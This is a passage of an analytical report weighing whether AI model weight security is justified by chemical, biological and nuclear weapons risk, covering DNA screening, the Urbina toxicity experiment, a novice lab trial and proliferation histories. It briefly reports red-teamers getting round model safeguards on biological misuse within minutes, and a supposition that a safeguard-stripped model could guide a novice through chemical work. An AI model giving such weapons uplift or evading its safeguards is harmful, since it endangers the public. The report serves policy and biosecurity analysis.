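Brent and McKelvey then tested three models from 2024 and reported that all three gave accurate guidance for recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Because this test was in biology and their chemical evidence comes from a man who worked without AI, neither measures what a model adds to a chemical weapons attempt.

### Laboratories that work by remote control

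Automation could eventually reduce the need for practical skill and weaken the controls on purchases. A "cloud laboratory" is a commercial facility whose customers send instructions over the internet, while robots and staff on site handle the materials. The OPCW group cites a RAND count of 15 organisations running such laboratories. In a "self-driving" laboratory, software also chooses each experiment based on the results of the last one.

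A customer of such a service doesn't handle precursors or operate the equipment, so monitoring based on purchases of chemicals and equipment may give "only a partial picture", the group wrote. Controls would depend on whether the company checks who its customers are and what they order. In some ways the company is a better checkpoint than a chemical supplier, because it sees the whole experiment rather than one ingredient. It can also refuse the job. The group recommended closer contact with these companies and wants a list of warning signs to help governments recognise misuse.

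For now, this is mostly a concern about the future. Self-driving systems are still most common in advanced research, and the group cites a 2025 review in which Tobias and Wahab consider the security problems manageable if people remain accountable and computer security is good. These laboratories are also generally set up for research, which needs small samples, so an attacker who wanted to kill many people would still need a plant that could produce much more.

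### Molecules that no schedule names

The best-known experiment on AI and chemical weapons used a small company's drug-discovery software rather than a chatbot. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had built a system that proposes new molecules and predicts how they will behave in the body. According to Tech Brew (2022), conference organisers asked the company to speak about how others might misuse such technology. Its scientists had never thought much about this, and they decided to try making the system favour molecules it predicted to be toxic, which it normally marked down.

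The system listed about 40,000 candidates in under six hours, including structures related to known chemical warfare agents. Fabio Urbina and three colleagues described the result in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. Suuberg (2022) was among those who drew attention to it, in *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use*. A King's College London researcher co-wrote the paper, and the university's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented it as a "wake-up call" for the drug industry.

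The wake-up call was fair, since the company's own experts had not seen the danger. But the figure of 40,000 molecules in six hours, nearly two a second, mainly reflects how fast computers work. Each one was a structure in a file with a predicted toxicity, and nobody made any of them. The paper doesn't show that anyone could make them, or that the predictions were right for molecules that no laboratory had studied. A usable weapon also needs properties other than toxicity.

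Precursor controls do little to directly restrict a molecule that is on no schedule, and its ingredients might be unlisted too. The OPCW group wrote that thousands of possible relatives of known agents may be similarly lethal but fall outside the current controls. It also thought that public prediction tools could let people with little formal training in chemistry search for toxic molecules without laboratory work that others might notice.

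Someone who used an AI model to find new chemical agents would gain little more than a list. There are records of how others made and used known agents, but the discoverer of a new one would have to work all of that out, starting with whether it can be made at all. A terrorist group that can't produce sarin is unlikely to do better with a molecule nobody has ever made. The list would be more useful to a government with skilled chemists and testing facilities, which might want an agent that other countries' detectors don't recognise. The Novichok agents came from a programme like that.

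Since 2022, much of the published work has used the same methods for defence. Researchers have predicted how toxic possible Novichok variants would be and what readings they would produce on laboratory instruments, so that detectors could identify a substance nobody has yet encountered. The OPCW group wants the inspectorate to make similar predictions for chemicals related to known agents before someone uses one. The group cites Urbina's paper as evidence of a dual-use concern, and does not report that anyone has since made a weapon from such a list.

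Weight security at the largest AI companies would not have prevented the 2022 experiment, because the model belonged to a small pharmaceutical firm. Anyone can already install some open-source tools for designing molecules or planning how to make them, without stealing a model. A stolen general-purpose model might add the ability to operate several such tools together and judge their output. The OPCW group expects AI agents that coordinate many stages of chemical work to become more important.

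### Do developers neglect chemistry?

Critics argue that AI companies concentrate on biology and hardly examine chemical weapons. *Smokey, This is not ’Nam*, a 2026 forum post, quotes Anthropic as saying that it focuses primarily on "biological risks with the largest consequences, such as pandemics". It also quotes a launch document in which OpenAI treated a model as having high capability in the "Biological and Chemical" domain, but described the threshold only in terms of severe biological harm.

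In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (TIME, 2026), Hersman and Nelson write that some companies publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic but don't detail whether they could help with a chemical attack. They consider a pandemic virus a poor stand-in for a chemical weapon because making and using sarin involves entirely different technical steps. They want separate tests for chemical weapons, and they think companies need governments' help to design them because companies lack the necessary classified information. They also suspect that someone who uses AI to explore a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one.

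The public evidence supports much of this. The UK AI Security Institute tests chemistry separately in its question sets, so the neglect is not total. But the protocol tests it describes in detail and its trial with novices both involve biological procedures. Safeguards against misuse also focus more on biology. The institute's experts needed ten minutes to get round one model's safeguards on biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. They often found it much easier to get round safeguards on requests outside biology.

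This is a good argument for better chemical tests and filters, but a weaker one for expensive weight security. If a public model already answers many chemical questions after a little manipulation, a stolen copy without filters adds less than it would in biology, where the safeguards are stronger. The institute also cites outside data that put open models four to eight months behind the best private ones. Any chemical advantage from stolen weights might therefore be available to everyone within a year, unless that gap has widened.

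The critics are right that a lack of tests doesn't show that the uplift is small. Developers who argue from material controls rely on the history of chemical terrorism and on general reasoning about precursors, neither of which measures what current models can do.

### Whether the harm is bounded

In the comments under *Smokey, This is not 'Nam*, one commenter argued that no AI model could replace controlled precursors, costly equipment and the practical skill needed to avoid poisoning oneself. Another replied that the equipment costs only thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, and that a model could probably guide a novice through the work if someone removed its safeguards. The first answered that such a budget would produce enough for an assassination at most, whereas Aum had spent about $30 million on its factory.

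Both cited unnamed experts, so readers can't check which has better support. But their claims about cost are compatible, because a small quantity may be cheap to make while a quantity that could kill thousands may need an industrial plant. If so, AI help is more likely to lead to small chemical attacks than to very large ones.

A poison also doesn't reproduce. An essay in Stuff (2024) says that toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that cause disease) can kill relatively small groups of people but can't cause a pandemic. The same is true of nerve agents and chlorine. The number of victims depends on how much of the agent the attacker makes and how well it spreads, and that number stops rising when the agent has dispersed.

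This limit matters when judging whether protecting weights is worth the cost. Karnofsky's thresholds were $10 billion in damage for a substantial likelihood and $100 billion for a nontrivial one. If each death counts as $10 million, close to the values US government agencies use when they weigh safety rules, these thresholds correspond to 1,000 and 10,000 deaths.

| Attack | Deaths | Damage at $10 million per death |
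|---|---|---|
| Tokyo subway, 1995 | 13 | $0.13 billion |
| Ghouta, 2013 (US estimate) | 1,429 | $14.3 billion |

Counting only deaths leaves out injuries, cleanup and lost business, which could be a large part of the total after an attack on a city centre. Even so, the Tokyo attack falls far short of the lower figure. The only attack in the table that passes it was carried out by an army backed by a chemical weapons programme. On this evidence, a terrorist group's attack would meet the test only if an AI model brought the group close to a state's abilities in both production and dispersal.

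Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports on a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland in which 272 researchers estimated a 12 percent chance that AI-enabled weapons and mass-harm capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030, even with efforts to prevent it. They defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. The category includes both chemical and biological weapons, so the estimate doesn't show how much of the risk the researchers attributed to chemical weapons.

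Hersman and Nelson object that attacks short of a pandemic are more probable and could still kill many people and devastate communities. A developer can't recall stolen weights, so an estimate of the damage should include the harm done by everyone who later uses them. That total could exceed the harm from any single attack. But the Tokyo attack killed 13 people, and it would take about 77 attacks like it to reach 1,000 deaths. Only attacks that would have failed or never happened without the stolen model should count toward the 77.

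## Why do material controls do less against biological weapons?

An attacker who wants to kill more people with a chemical needs more of it, but bacteria and viruses can multiply, both in the attacker's laboratory and, if they are contagious, among the victims. Controls on quantity therefore do much less against them.

### Growth before and after an attack

A population of bacteria that doubles every hour grows about a thousandfold in ten hours and about a billionfold in thirty, as long as it has food and space. Viruses multiply in a similar way inside living cells. Biology therefore has no equivalent of the significant quantity, the IAEA's measure of a bomb's worth of material. A few grams of stolen highly enriched uranium are far too little for a bomb, but a much smaller living sample can be enough to grow a full stock. Inventories are also less useful, because a laboratory can grow more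 to replace what it uses, so a stolen sample may leave no gap in the records.

Contagious agents keep multiplying after an attack. If each infected person infects two others, one case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If the attacker infected ten people instead of one, the outbreak would reach that size three or four rounds sooner. Its final size would depend much more on how contagious the disease was, how many people were immune and how well governments responded than on how many people the attacker infected. The amount released still has some effect, because a very small outbreak can die out by chance.

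In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues call for tests of AI models to focus on abilities that could help cause a pandemic, or a comparable outbreak among animals or plants, partly because there may be little chance to stop such harm once it has started.

Biological weapons differ most from chemical weapons when the agent is contagious, but many biological agents are not. Anthrax rarely passes from person to person, so the harm it does depends on the amount released, as with toxins. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist who worked with anthrax at an army laboratory.

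| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum material | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of U-235 in HEU, by the IAEA's measure | No fixed minimum, but killing many people outdoors generally takes a large quantity | No meaningful minimum for agents that can grow |
| Natural or lawful sources | No usable natural source; a few governments control most of the stock | Large lawful markets for many precursors and toxic chemicals | Infected people and animals, the environment, laboratories, DNA suppliers |
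| Treaty verification | IAEA inspections, mainly in countries without nuclear weapons | OPCW inspections of declared plants | None |
| What outsiders can detect | Enrichment and reprocessing plants, radiation, some losses from inventories | Large factories, large orders, chemical traces | Some suspicious DNA orders, but often nothing until people fall ill |
| Worst plausible harm | A destroyed city, with tens or hundreds of thousands of deaths | Thousands of deaths | A pandemic with millions of deaths |

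The last entry comes from natural disease. The World Health Organization estimated that the Covid-19 pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, but no deliberate attack has started a pandemic. The case for treating biology as the greater danger therefore rests on a kind of attack that has never happened, whereas nuclear weapons have destroyed two cities. Still, the possible harm is so large that even a small chance of it matters. At $10 million per death, a pandemic that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of damage, 100 times the higher of Karnofsky's two thresholds. A 1 in 1,000 chance of such a pandemic would mean $10 billion in expected damage.

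Biological weapons production is hard to detect because vaccine factories and hospitals also use equipment for growing microbes, whereas centrifuge plants for enriching uranium have few other purposes. Border checks are also weak. US agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*. Small unlabelled samples of engineered material can look like any other laboratory shipment.

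### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned these weapons since 1975, and almost every country has joined it. Like the chemical treaty, it restricts materials according to their purpose, so members may hold microbes and toxins only in types and quantities that have a peaceful justification. Unlike the chemical treaty, it created no inspection body. A small office in Geneva supports the members. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action.

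The Soviet Union joined the treaty at the start and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1995 governments began to negotiate a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would be unlikely to catch cheaters and might expose commercial and defence secrets. The first objection has some force, because a biological weapons programme could keep a small stock and grow more when it wanted to, whereas chemical inspectors can compare a factory's output with its declaration. In 2022 members returned to the question and set up a working group on strengthening the treaty.

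Governments also keep lists of dangerous agents. American laboratories must register before holding anything on the "select agent" list, and the Australia Group's export controls cover microbes and toxins as well as chemicals. These rules make theft from a laboratory harder, but they have no effect on the same microbes in nature and are poorly suited to organisms that researchers have altered. In July 2026 the United States moved its rules for federally funded research away from lists of agents. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), the new policy requires institutions to consider what an experiment could produce, whichever agent it uses.

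Smallpox is the pathogen best suited to the kind of physical controls used for plutonium. Vaccination eliminated the disease in nature, and only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold the virus, so locks and guards can do a lot to secure it. But in 2002 scientists announced that they had made poliovirus from chemically produced genetic material, without a natural sample. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) dates private efforts to prevent misuse of the technology from that result.

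### Screening DNA orders

Many laboratories order custom DNA from companies. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a worrying match, they look into the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Screening is biology's closest equivalent to a precursor control, and it examines information as well as controlling material, because each order includes the sequence the customer wants.

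Most of this began as voluntary practice. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, reports that many suppliers already screen and favour a legal duty to do so. Several screening programs are free, but screening delays some orders and occasionally loses the supplier a sale, so a supplier that skips it can gain business. Gammack, a supplier whose own company screens, calls the arrangement "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*.

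American law covers only part of the market. In 2024 the government made screening a condition of federal funding for life science research, but in May 2025 the president ordered agencies to revise or replace that framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. It will take full effect in October 2027, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative.

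Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal life science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The same applies to benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Suppliers must screen orders, verify customers, report suspicious requests and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the screening software. Researchers can lose federal funding for up to five years for a violation. These terms are much stronger than in 2024, when suppliers attested to their own compliance.

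The policy does not cover companies, private laboratories or individuals who take no federal money. Suppliers that sell to both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Two bills in Congress would close this gap. The Senate bill would direct the Commerce Department to require all gene synthesis providers to screen, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). In mid-November 2026, both bills were still awaiting a vote, and NTI hoped for a combined law early in the next Congress.

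Britain's October 2024 guidance asks suppliers to screen but doesn't require it. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed binding duties in a draft Biotech Act, which needs approval from the European Parliament and the member governments to become law. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, compares American policy with British, European and New Zealand initiatives. She suggests that American rules could spread through trade, because foreign suppliers that want access to the US market would have to screen too. That could happen faster than a treaty, but it would do little about suppliers with no American customers.

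### The Microsoft-led test

Screening works best when an order resembles a sequence already in the database. AI tools for designing proteins make screening less reliable because they can propose a different sequence that may have the same function. In 2023, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and two colleagues used such a tool to redesign the toxin ricin on a computer. The Tech (2025) reports that they sent the redesigned sequences to four DNA companies as a test, and nearly all passed screening.

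Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) then published a larger study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, in *Science*. According to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, the researchers generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, and thousands got past screening software. Before publishing, the team warned the software's makers and helped them repair it. In a second trial, the repaired tools caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences, GlobalSpec reports.

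The first result, almost nothing, can't be compared directly with the 97 percent, because the first is for variants of one toxin and the second is for the sequences that the team judged most dangerous in a broader set. All of the variants were also computer predictions. Nobody knows how many would have worked as toxins, so some of the sequences that passed may have been harmless.

The study is good evidence that AI can weaken a screening system, but it doesn't show that AI can design a virus that could cause a pandemic. Ricin can't spread from one person to another, and a sequence for one altered protein is far simpler than a working virus, in which many parts have to function together.

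The repair is encouraging because it was quick, required no new treaty or equipment, and came from researchers who found the problem first and told the right people. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought it would be harder to predict dangerous proteins that nobody has yet made.

### Is laboratory skill a better barrier?

If biology takes skill that an AI model can't supply, weak material controls matter less, because stolen weights would add little. Danzig thought that growing bacteria required a hands-on feel, but Brent and McKelvey warn against relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial on the question, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

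Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resembled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a stand-in chosen for safety. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols and no teacher. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biological requests.

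| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The groups in the first row differ by only one person, which is no reason to think that AI made people perform worse. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but chance could explain each of those differences when Hong and colleagues analysed everyone who had enrolled. They then combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62. They chose this calculation after seeing that few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

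The AI group made somewhat more partial progress. More of its members got through 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and those who succeeded at cell culture did so about six days sooner. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, concludes that AI probably had no large effect as of mid-2025, though there were signs that it helped modestly.

AI helped participants in the laboratory trial much less than written tests had led people to expect. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an account by one of the trial's researchers (METR 2026). The UK AI Security Institute's planning study also found that AI gave people a large advantage, but they only had to write a plan. Participants in the laboratory had to ask the right question, recognise a wrong answer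 and carry out the right one by hand. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial is weaker evidence about later models. Participants had trouble when the models gave them incorrect genetic sequences or recommended the wrong reagents (the substances used in an experiment). These are errors of knowledge, which a better model might not make. RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio examined the participants' conversations and found frequent bad advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. If wrong answers explain much of the result, it could change within one generation of models. Progress in AI would matter less if participants failed because they lacked manual skill, at least until robots do more of the work.

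The trial also did not cover people with some training, who might get further with the same help, or teams with more than eight weeks. Its conditions were fairly close to a thief's, because the models ran without their safety classifiers. But the comparison was with the internet alone, so the advantage of a stolen model over the AI tools already available to everyone would probably have been smaller than 1.4.

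Nine of the 153 participants, or one in 17, finished the core tasks, and five of those nine were in the internet group, which had no AI. In the nuclear illustration, scarce material held a group's chance of success to 1 in 1,000. On this evidence, the need for laboratory skill limits success much less than scarce material does. The comparison overstates the novices' chances, because the organisers gave them the laboratory and the materials, and a real attack would require more steps after the core tasks. But the trial does not support the idea that the need for skill in biology protects the public as well as the scarcity of plutonium does.

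### Could universal screening fill the gap?

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined biologists, security experts and DNA companies in an open letter calling for mandatory screening of nucleic acid synthesis. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, helped organise the coalition and describes it in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). In a letter to the White House, the US senator Jon Ossoff (2026) quotes the signatories as seeing "a real possibility" that knowledge barriers to biological weapons would meaningfully erode. AI companies gain from a rule that burdens another industry, but the leaders of the DNA companies that would bear the burden also signed.

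If every supplier in the world screened every order, synthetic DNA would become a regulated material, like many chemical precursors. In some respects, this control would work better than those on chemicals. Suppliers can check what a DNA sequence encodes, whereas an order for an industrial chemical reveals little about the buyer's plans. Few customers have a lawful need for the genome of a pandemic virus, so suppliers could refuse most such requests with little harm to research. Screening also covers small orders, which fall below the chemical treaty's thresholds.

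Material controls do less against biological weapons because an attacker can grow a pathogen and so has to acquire it only once. Mediocre checks can add up to good protection against someone who must keep buying. Suppose that stocking a chemical weapons factory takes twenty purchases, each with a 10 percent chance of alerting the police. The chance of completing all of them unnoticed is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. An attacker who needs a single DNA order would face the same odds only if screening caught 88 percent of such orders.

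Synthetic DNA is also only one source of material for a biological weapon. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report on the American policy (王, 2026), cites Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who notes that there are many ways to alter DNA without making it from scratch. She adds that the policy applies only to new benchtop machines, although many older ones are in use. Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* had already warned that neither national nor international rules adequately covered these devices. Pannu and colleagues call screening critical but insufficient, partly because some groups and countries won't comply.

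People who have worked for years to spread screening share some of these doubts. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write for Sentinel Bio, which funds such work. By 2030, they want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want to keep outsiders from learning which suppliers might let an order through, so that every attempt carries a risk. But they concede that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself because of new laboratory techniques, and that AI agents may defeat many current procedures unless developers improve them. They would give up on screening if it were no longer robust enough, and are starting a programme on other checkpoints, including contract laboratories and stores of live pathogens.

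If all of these measures together stopped nine attempts in ten, they would remove 90 percent of the extra risk from AI, compared with half in the chemical illustration and 99.9 percent in the nuclear one. That would be a good reason to pass the bills in Congress. But one attempt in ten would remain, and a pandemic that killed a million people would cause about 700 times as many deaths as the US government counted in Ghouta.

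## Does the argument hold when a state steals the weights?

The two highest levels on RAND's scale, SL4 and SL5, are meant to stop governments. Unlike terrorist groups, governments can build enrichment plants, run reactors and order their own chemical companies to make precursors. Material controls slow governments down, but several have still got past the controls. An argument that relies on scarce material is therefore weakest against the attackers who would make SL4 or SL5 necessary.

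The argument is weaker when a state steals the weights, and how much weaker depends on the state. Nine countries already have nuclear weapons, a few more are threshold states, and most of the rest have no nuclear industry.

### States that already have the bomb

Nuclear-armed states already have the material, working designs and people who know how to maintain their weapons, so stolen weights couldn't give them a first bomb but might help them improve the weapons they have. The Federation of American Scientists reports that more than 60 specialists who met in February 2026 expected AI to automate parts of weapons research that have plenty of data, such as simulating explosions or predicting how warheads age. The specialists considered this one of the less risky uses of AI in nuclear forces, and worried far more about AI advising leaders during a crisis.

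The report also warns that AI could help an attacker find a rival's hidden weapons. A government that feared losing its weapons this way might use them early. This serious danger comes from a model's ability to analyse images and sensor data, so a developer who wanted to keep that ability from foreign armed forces would need to protect the weights even if the model knew nothing about nuclear physics.

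David Allison and Stephen Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, raise the possibility that AI could help an established nuclear power develop a pure-fusion warhead. Today's thermonuclear weapons need fissile material because they use a fission explosion to start the fusion. A pure-fusion warhead would need none, so controls on uranium and plutonium would not limit it. No country has announced such a weapon, and Allison and Herzog mention the idea only in passing.

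Several of the strongest cyber powers, including the United States, Russia and China, already have nuclear weapons. Some of the states most able to steal a well-guarded model would therefore gain the least from its nuclear knowledge.

### States without a nuclear industry

A government that has no enrichment or reprocessing plant starts with the same problem as a terrorist group, although it has far more money and time. According to Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a country that wants a bomb needs, among other things, fissile material, physicists, chemists, computing power, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, a test site, and institutions that can manage a large construction project. An AI model could do some of the specialists' work, but the government would still need everything else on the list.

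Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, thinks the material barrier is lower than this suggests. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he studied centrifuge development in 20 countries and concluded that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials. Plants using such centrifuges are also very hard to detect. Kemp found that existing policies would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes (MIT News, *3 Questions Scott Kemp Rethinking Nuclear Security Efforts*).

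If Kemp is right, material controls hold back far fewer states than the argument implies, but a stolen model would also add less. On his account, a country that can already build a centrifuge doesn't need AI to learn how, and it lacks a bomb mainly because it doesn't want one. He therefore suggests that policy should concentrate on governments' motives. But some governments did want a bomb, tried for decades and failed, which counts against his view.

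### Where weapons programmes lost time

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, used archives and fieldwork to reconstruct two of those failures. She summarises them in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, published in War on the Rocks.

Saddam Hussein became more determined to get nuclear weapons after Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor complex in June 1981, but his programme made little progress. In 1985 his leading scientists promised a breakthrough by 1990 without specifying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, and nobody wanted to tell him. Rival agencies spent days in meetings blaming each other for delays. The programme began to improve after Saddam put his son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, in charge. Kamil broke a rule against seeking help abroad and bought equipment from Germany and elsewhere. Braut-Hegghammer thinks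 Iraq would most likely have acquired nuclear weapons in the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait in 1990 and set off the Gulf War.

Libya spent enormous sums over three decades and never came close to building a nuclear weapon. It had so few scientists that it couldn't dismiss those who failed to turn up for work. It hired foreigners, and some of its Egyptian staff went on strike in 1977. Laboratory equipment broke and nobody could repair it. Technicians left other machines unopened, fearing that the unsteady electricity supply would ruin them. Sand clogged the cooling pipes of the research reactor. Its scientists worked on centrifuges throughout the 1980s and produced nothing.

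Libya then turned to the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan to buy what it couldn't make. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked in the Netherlands for a contractor linked to Urenco, the European enrichment company, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the Technology*. He took centrifuge plans back to Pakistan, and his network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya also bought warhead designs, apparently for more than $50 million. An American weapons expert quoted by OODA Loop (2004) said the Libyans had acquired both the kitchen equipment "and the recipes". Libya still had no bomb when it gave up the programme in late 2003.

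Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that Khan's centrifuge plans slowed the countries that used them. He writes that Urenco had already abandoned the design when Khan stole it. The plans were incomplete and partly wrong, and they didn't explain why the designers had chosen particular materials or dimensions. Pakistan dropped a simpler design in favour of the stolen one and took an estimated six years to finish its centrifuge, while countries that developed simple centrifuges themselves took two years on average. Because Khan's customers all used the same parts, American and British intelligence could also follow the trade. They knew about shipments to Libya by 2000, and in 2003 they had a ship carrying centrifuge parts intercepted after tracking its cargo from the factory.

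The six-year and two-year figures are for different machines, so they aren't directly comparable. The claim that the network was, on balance, good for nonproliferation is also hard to accept, because Pakistan got the bomb and Iran eventually overcame its early trouble and enriched uranium to 60 percent. But Montgomery's account is good evidence that stolen technical knowledge can be worth much less to a government than it appears.

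### What expert advice could have shortened

Unlike stolen plans, an AI model can answer its user's questions. The last column of the table is a judgement, based on these histories, of how much a very good adviser might have helped with each kind of delay. Nobody has tested this.

| Source of delay | What happened | Likely value of expert advice |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of technology | Pakistan, Iran and Libya adopted a complicated design from incomplete plans | High, if leaders listened |
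| Production engineering | Libya worked on centrifuges for a decade without results | Moderate: an adviser can diagnose faults but can't supply workshops or practised hands |
| Staff | Libya had too few scientists and nobody to repair its equipment | Moderate: advice can replace some specialists but few technicians |
| Procurement | Programmes depended on foreign suppliers, whom intelligence agencies could watch | Low |
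| Management | Iraqi agencies fought each other and hid delays from Saddam | Low |

On this reading, expert advice would have helped Iraq more than Libya. Iraq had scientists and some industry, and it was making progress by the end of the 1980s, so better engineering advice might have helped it build a weapon sooner. Libya mainly lacked institutions that could use such advice. Braut-Hegghammer attributes this partly to dictators like Saddam and Muammar Gaddafi weakening the state to protect their own power, which makes them less able to run a complex technical project, including one that relies heavily on outside help.

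Montgomery expects AI to run into the same obstacles as earlier technologies and to have little net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons, partly because it also helps governments detect secret programmes. Allison and Herzog think he relies too much on cases involving hardware. Companies everywhere already use general-purpose AI, so a government can find people who know how to work with it. They compare this with Ukraine, where drone-racing enthusiasts formed the core of military drone operations. A model may also pass on practical know-how that a blueprint leaves out.

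They have a point about blueprints, but the rest of their reply weakens the case for guarding weights. If a government's engineers already use commercial or openly available AI, a stolen model helps them only where it outperforms those tools. If open models still trail the best private ones by only four to eight months, a government starting a six-year centrifuge project could wait and legally download a similar model.

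### The hard case

A government that already has its nuclear material and is in a hurry has less reason to wait. Enrichment and reprocessing plants are large and leave traces, but Allison and Herzog point out that the final stage, turning material into a deliverable weapon, can take place in small laboratories and is hard to observe. A stolen model might shorten that stage. Other governments would then have less time to respond, and might not know that the work had begun.

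Threshold states are the clearest exception to the argument from material controls, but few of them would need a stolen model's help. Allison and Herzog count roughly ten technically advanced members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that know how to produce fissile material and have not built weapons. Japan, for instance, has plenty of plutonium and many physicists. Montgomery lists Japan, Sweden, Switzerland, Australia and West Germany among the countries whose programmes never got past exploration, apparently because they had no clear motive to continue, and a better AI model would not have given them one.

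A stolen model would be most useful to a government that has material or can soon produce it, wants a weapon, and is short of the right experts. The government would also need hackers good enough to steal the weights. Iran fits much of this description, with capable state hackers and a stock of enriched uranium that inspectors can't locate, but it has run a large enrichment programme for many years and so may not lack much expertise. Probably very few governments, perhaps one or two, meet all four conditions at any one time. That isn't enough to dismiss the risk, because a single new nuclear-armed state could start a regional arms race or a war.

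### A simulation of secret programmes

Allison and Herzog have tried to estimate how AI could change the chance that a state builds a weapon in secret. Their Relative Advantage Index is the difference between two scores at time *t*:

RAI(*t*) = P(*t*) − D(*t*)

P is how well technology, including AI, helps a state hide a weapons programme. D is how well inspectors and intelligence agencies can find one. Allison and Herzog set P at 20 and D at 50 in 2025, so the index, P minus D, starts at −30. P then follows an S-shaped curve up to a ceiling of 120, because even with perfect design help a state faces physical limits on material and production. D rises by 5 points after three years and 4 more after seven, in steps because governments have tended to improve detection only after a crisis. The chance of catching a programme falls as the index rises, but never below 10 percent.

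They assume that each of the ten advanced states has a 0.5 percent chance per year of starting a secret attempt, which averages to one attempt every 20 years. They compare three speeds of technical progress, and also test a large early investment in detection and the possibility that governments make up to four times as many attempts once hiding them becomes easy.

| Scenario | Hiding technology doubles every | Baseline | Better detection | More attempts | Both |
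|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | 16% | about 0% | 16% | about 0% |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

The percentages are chances of at least one undetected attempt within ten years. In the slowest scenario, the ability to hide an attempt overtakes the ability to detect one after a little over six years. In the fastest, this happens after about 13 months, which is why the extra investment in detection hardly helps. For that scenario, Allison and Herzog see more promise in export controls, limits on access to model weights, and efforts to reduce states' desire for nuclear weapons.

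These results come from a model rather than evidence, and the paper says its index is "not intended as a predictive tool". Nobody has measured the quantities behind the scores of 20, 50 and 120. With the starting gap the paper chose, its equations imply that inspectors would catch a secret programme today more than 99.99 percent of the time, although inspectors largely missed Iraq's programme before 1991. Once the score for hiding is ten points above the score for detection, the chance of detection is about 12 percent. The results therefore depend heavily on when one invented score passes the other.

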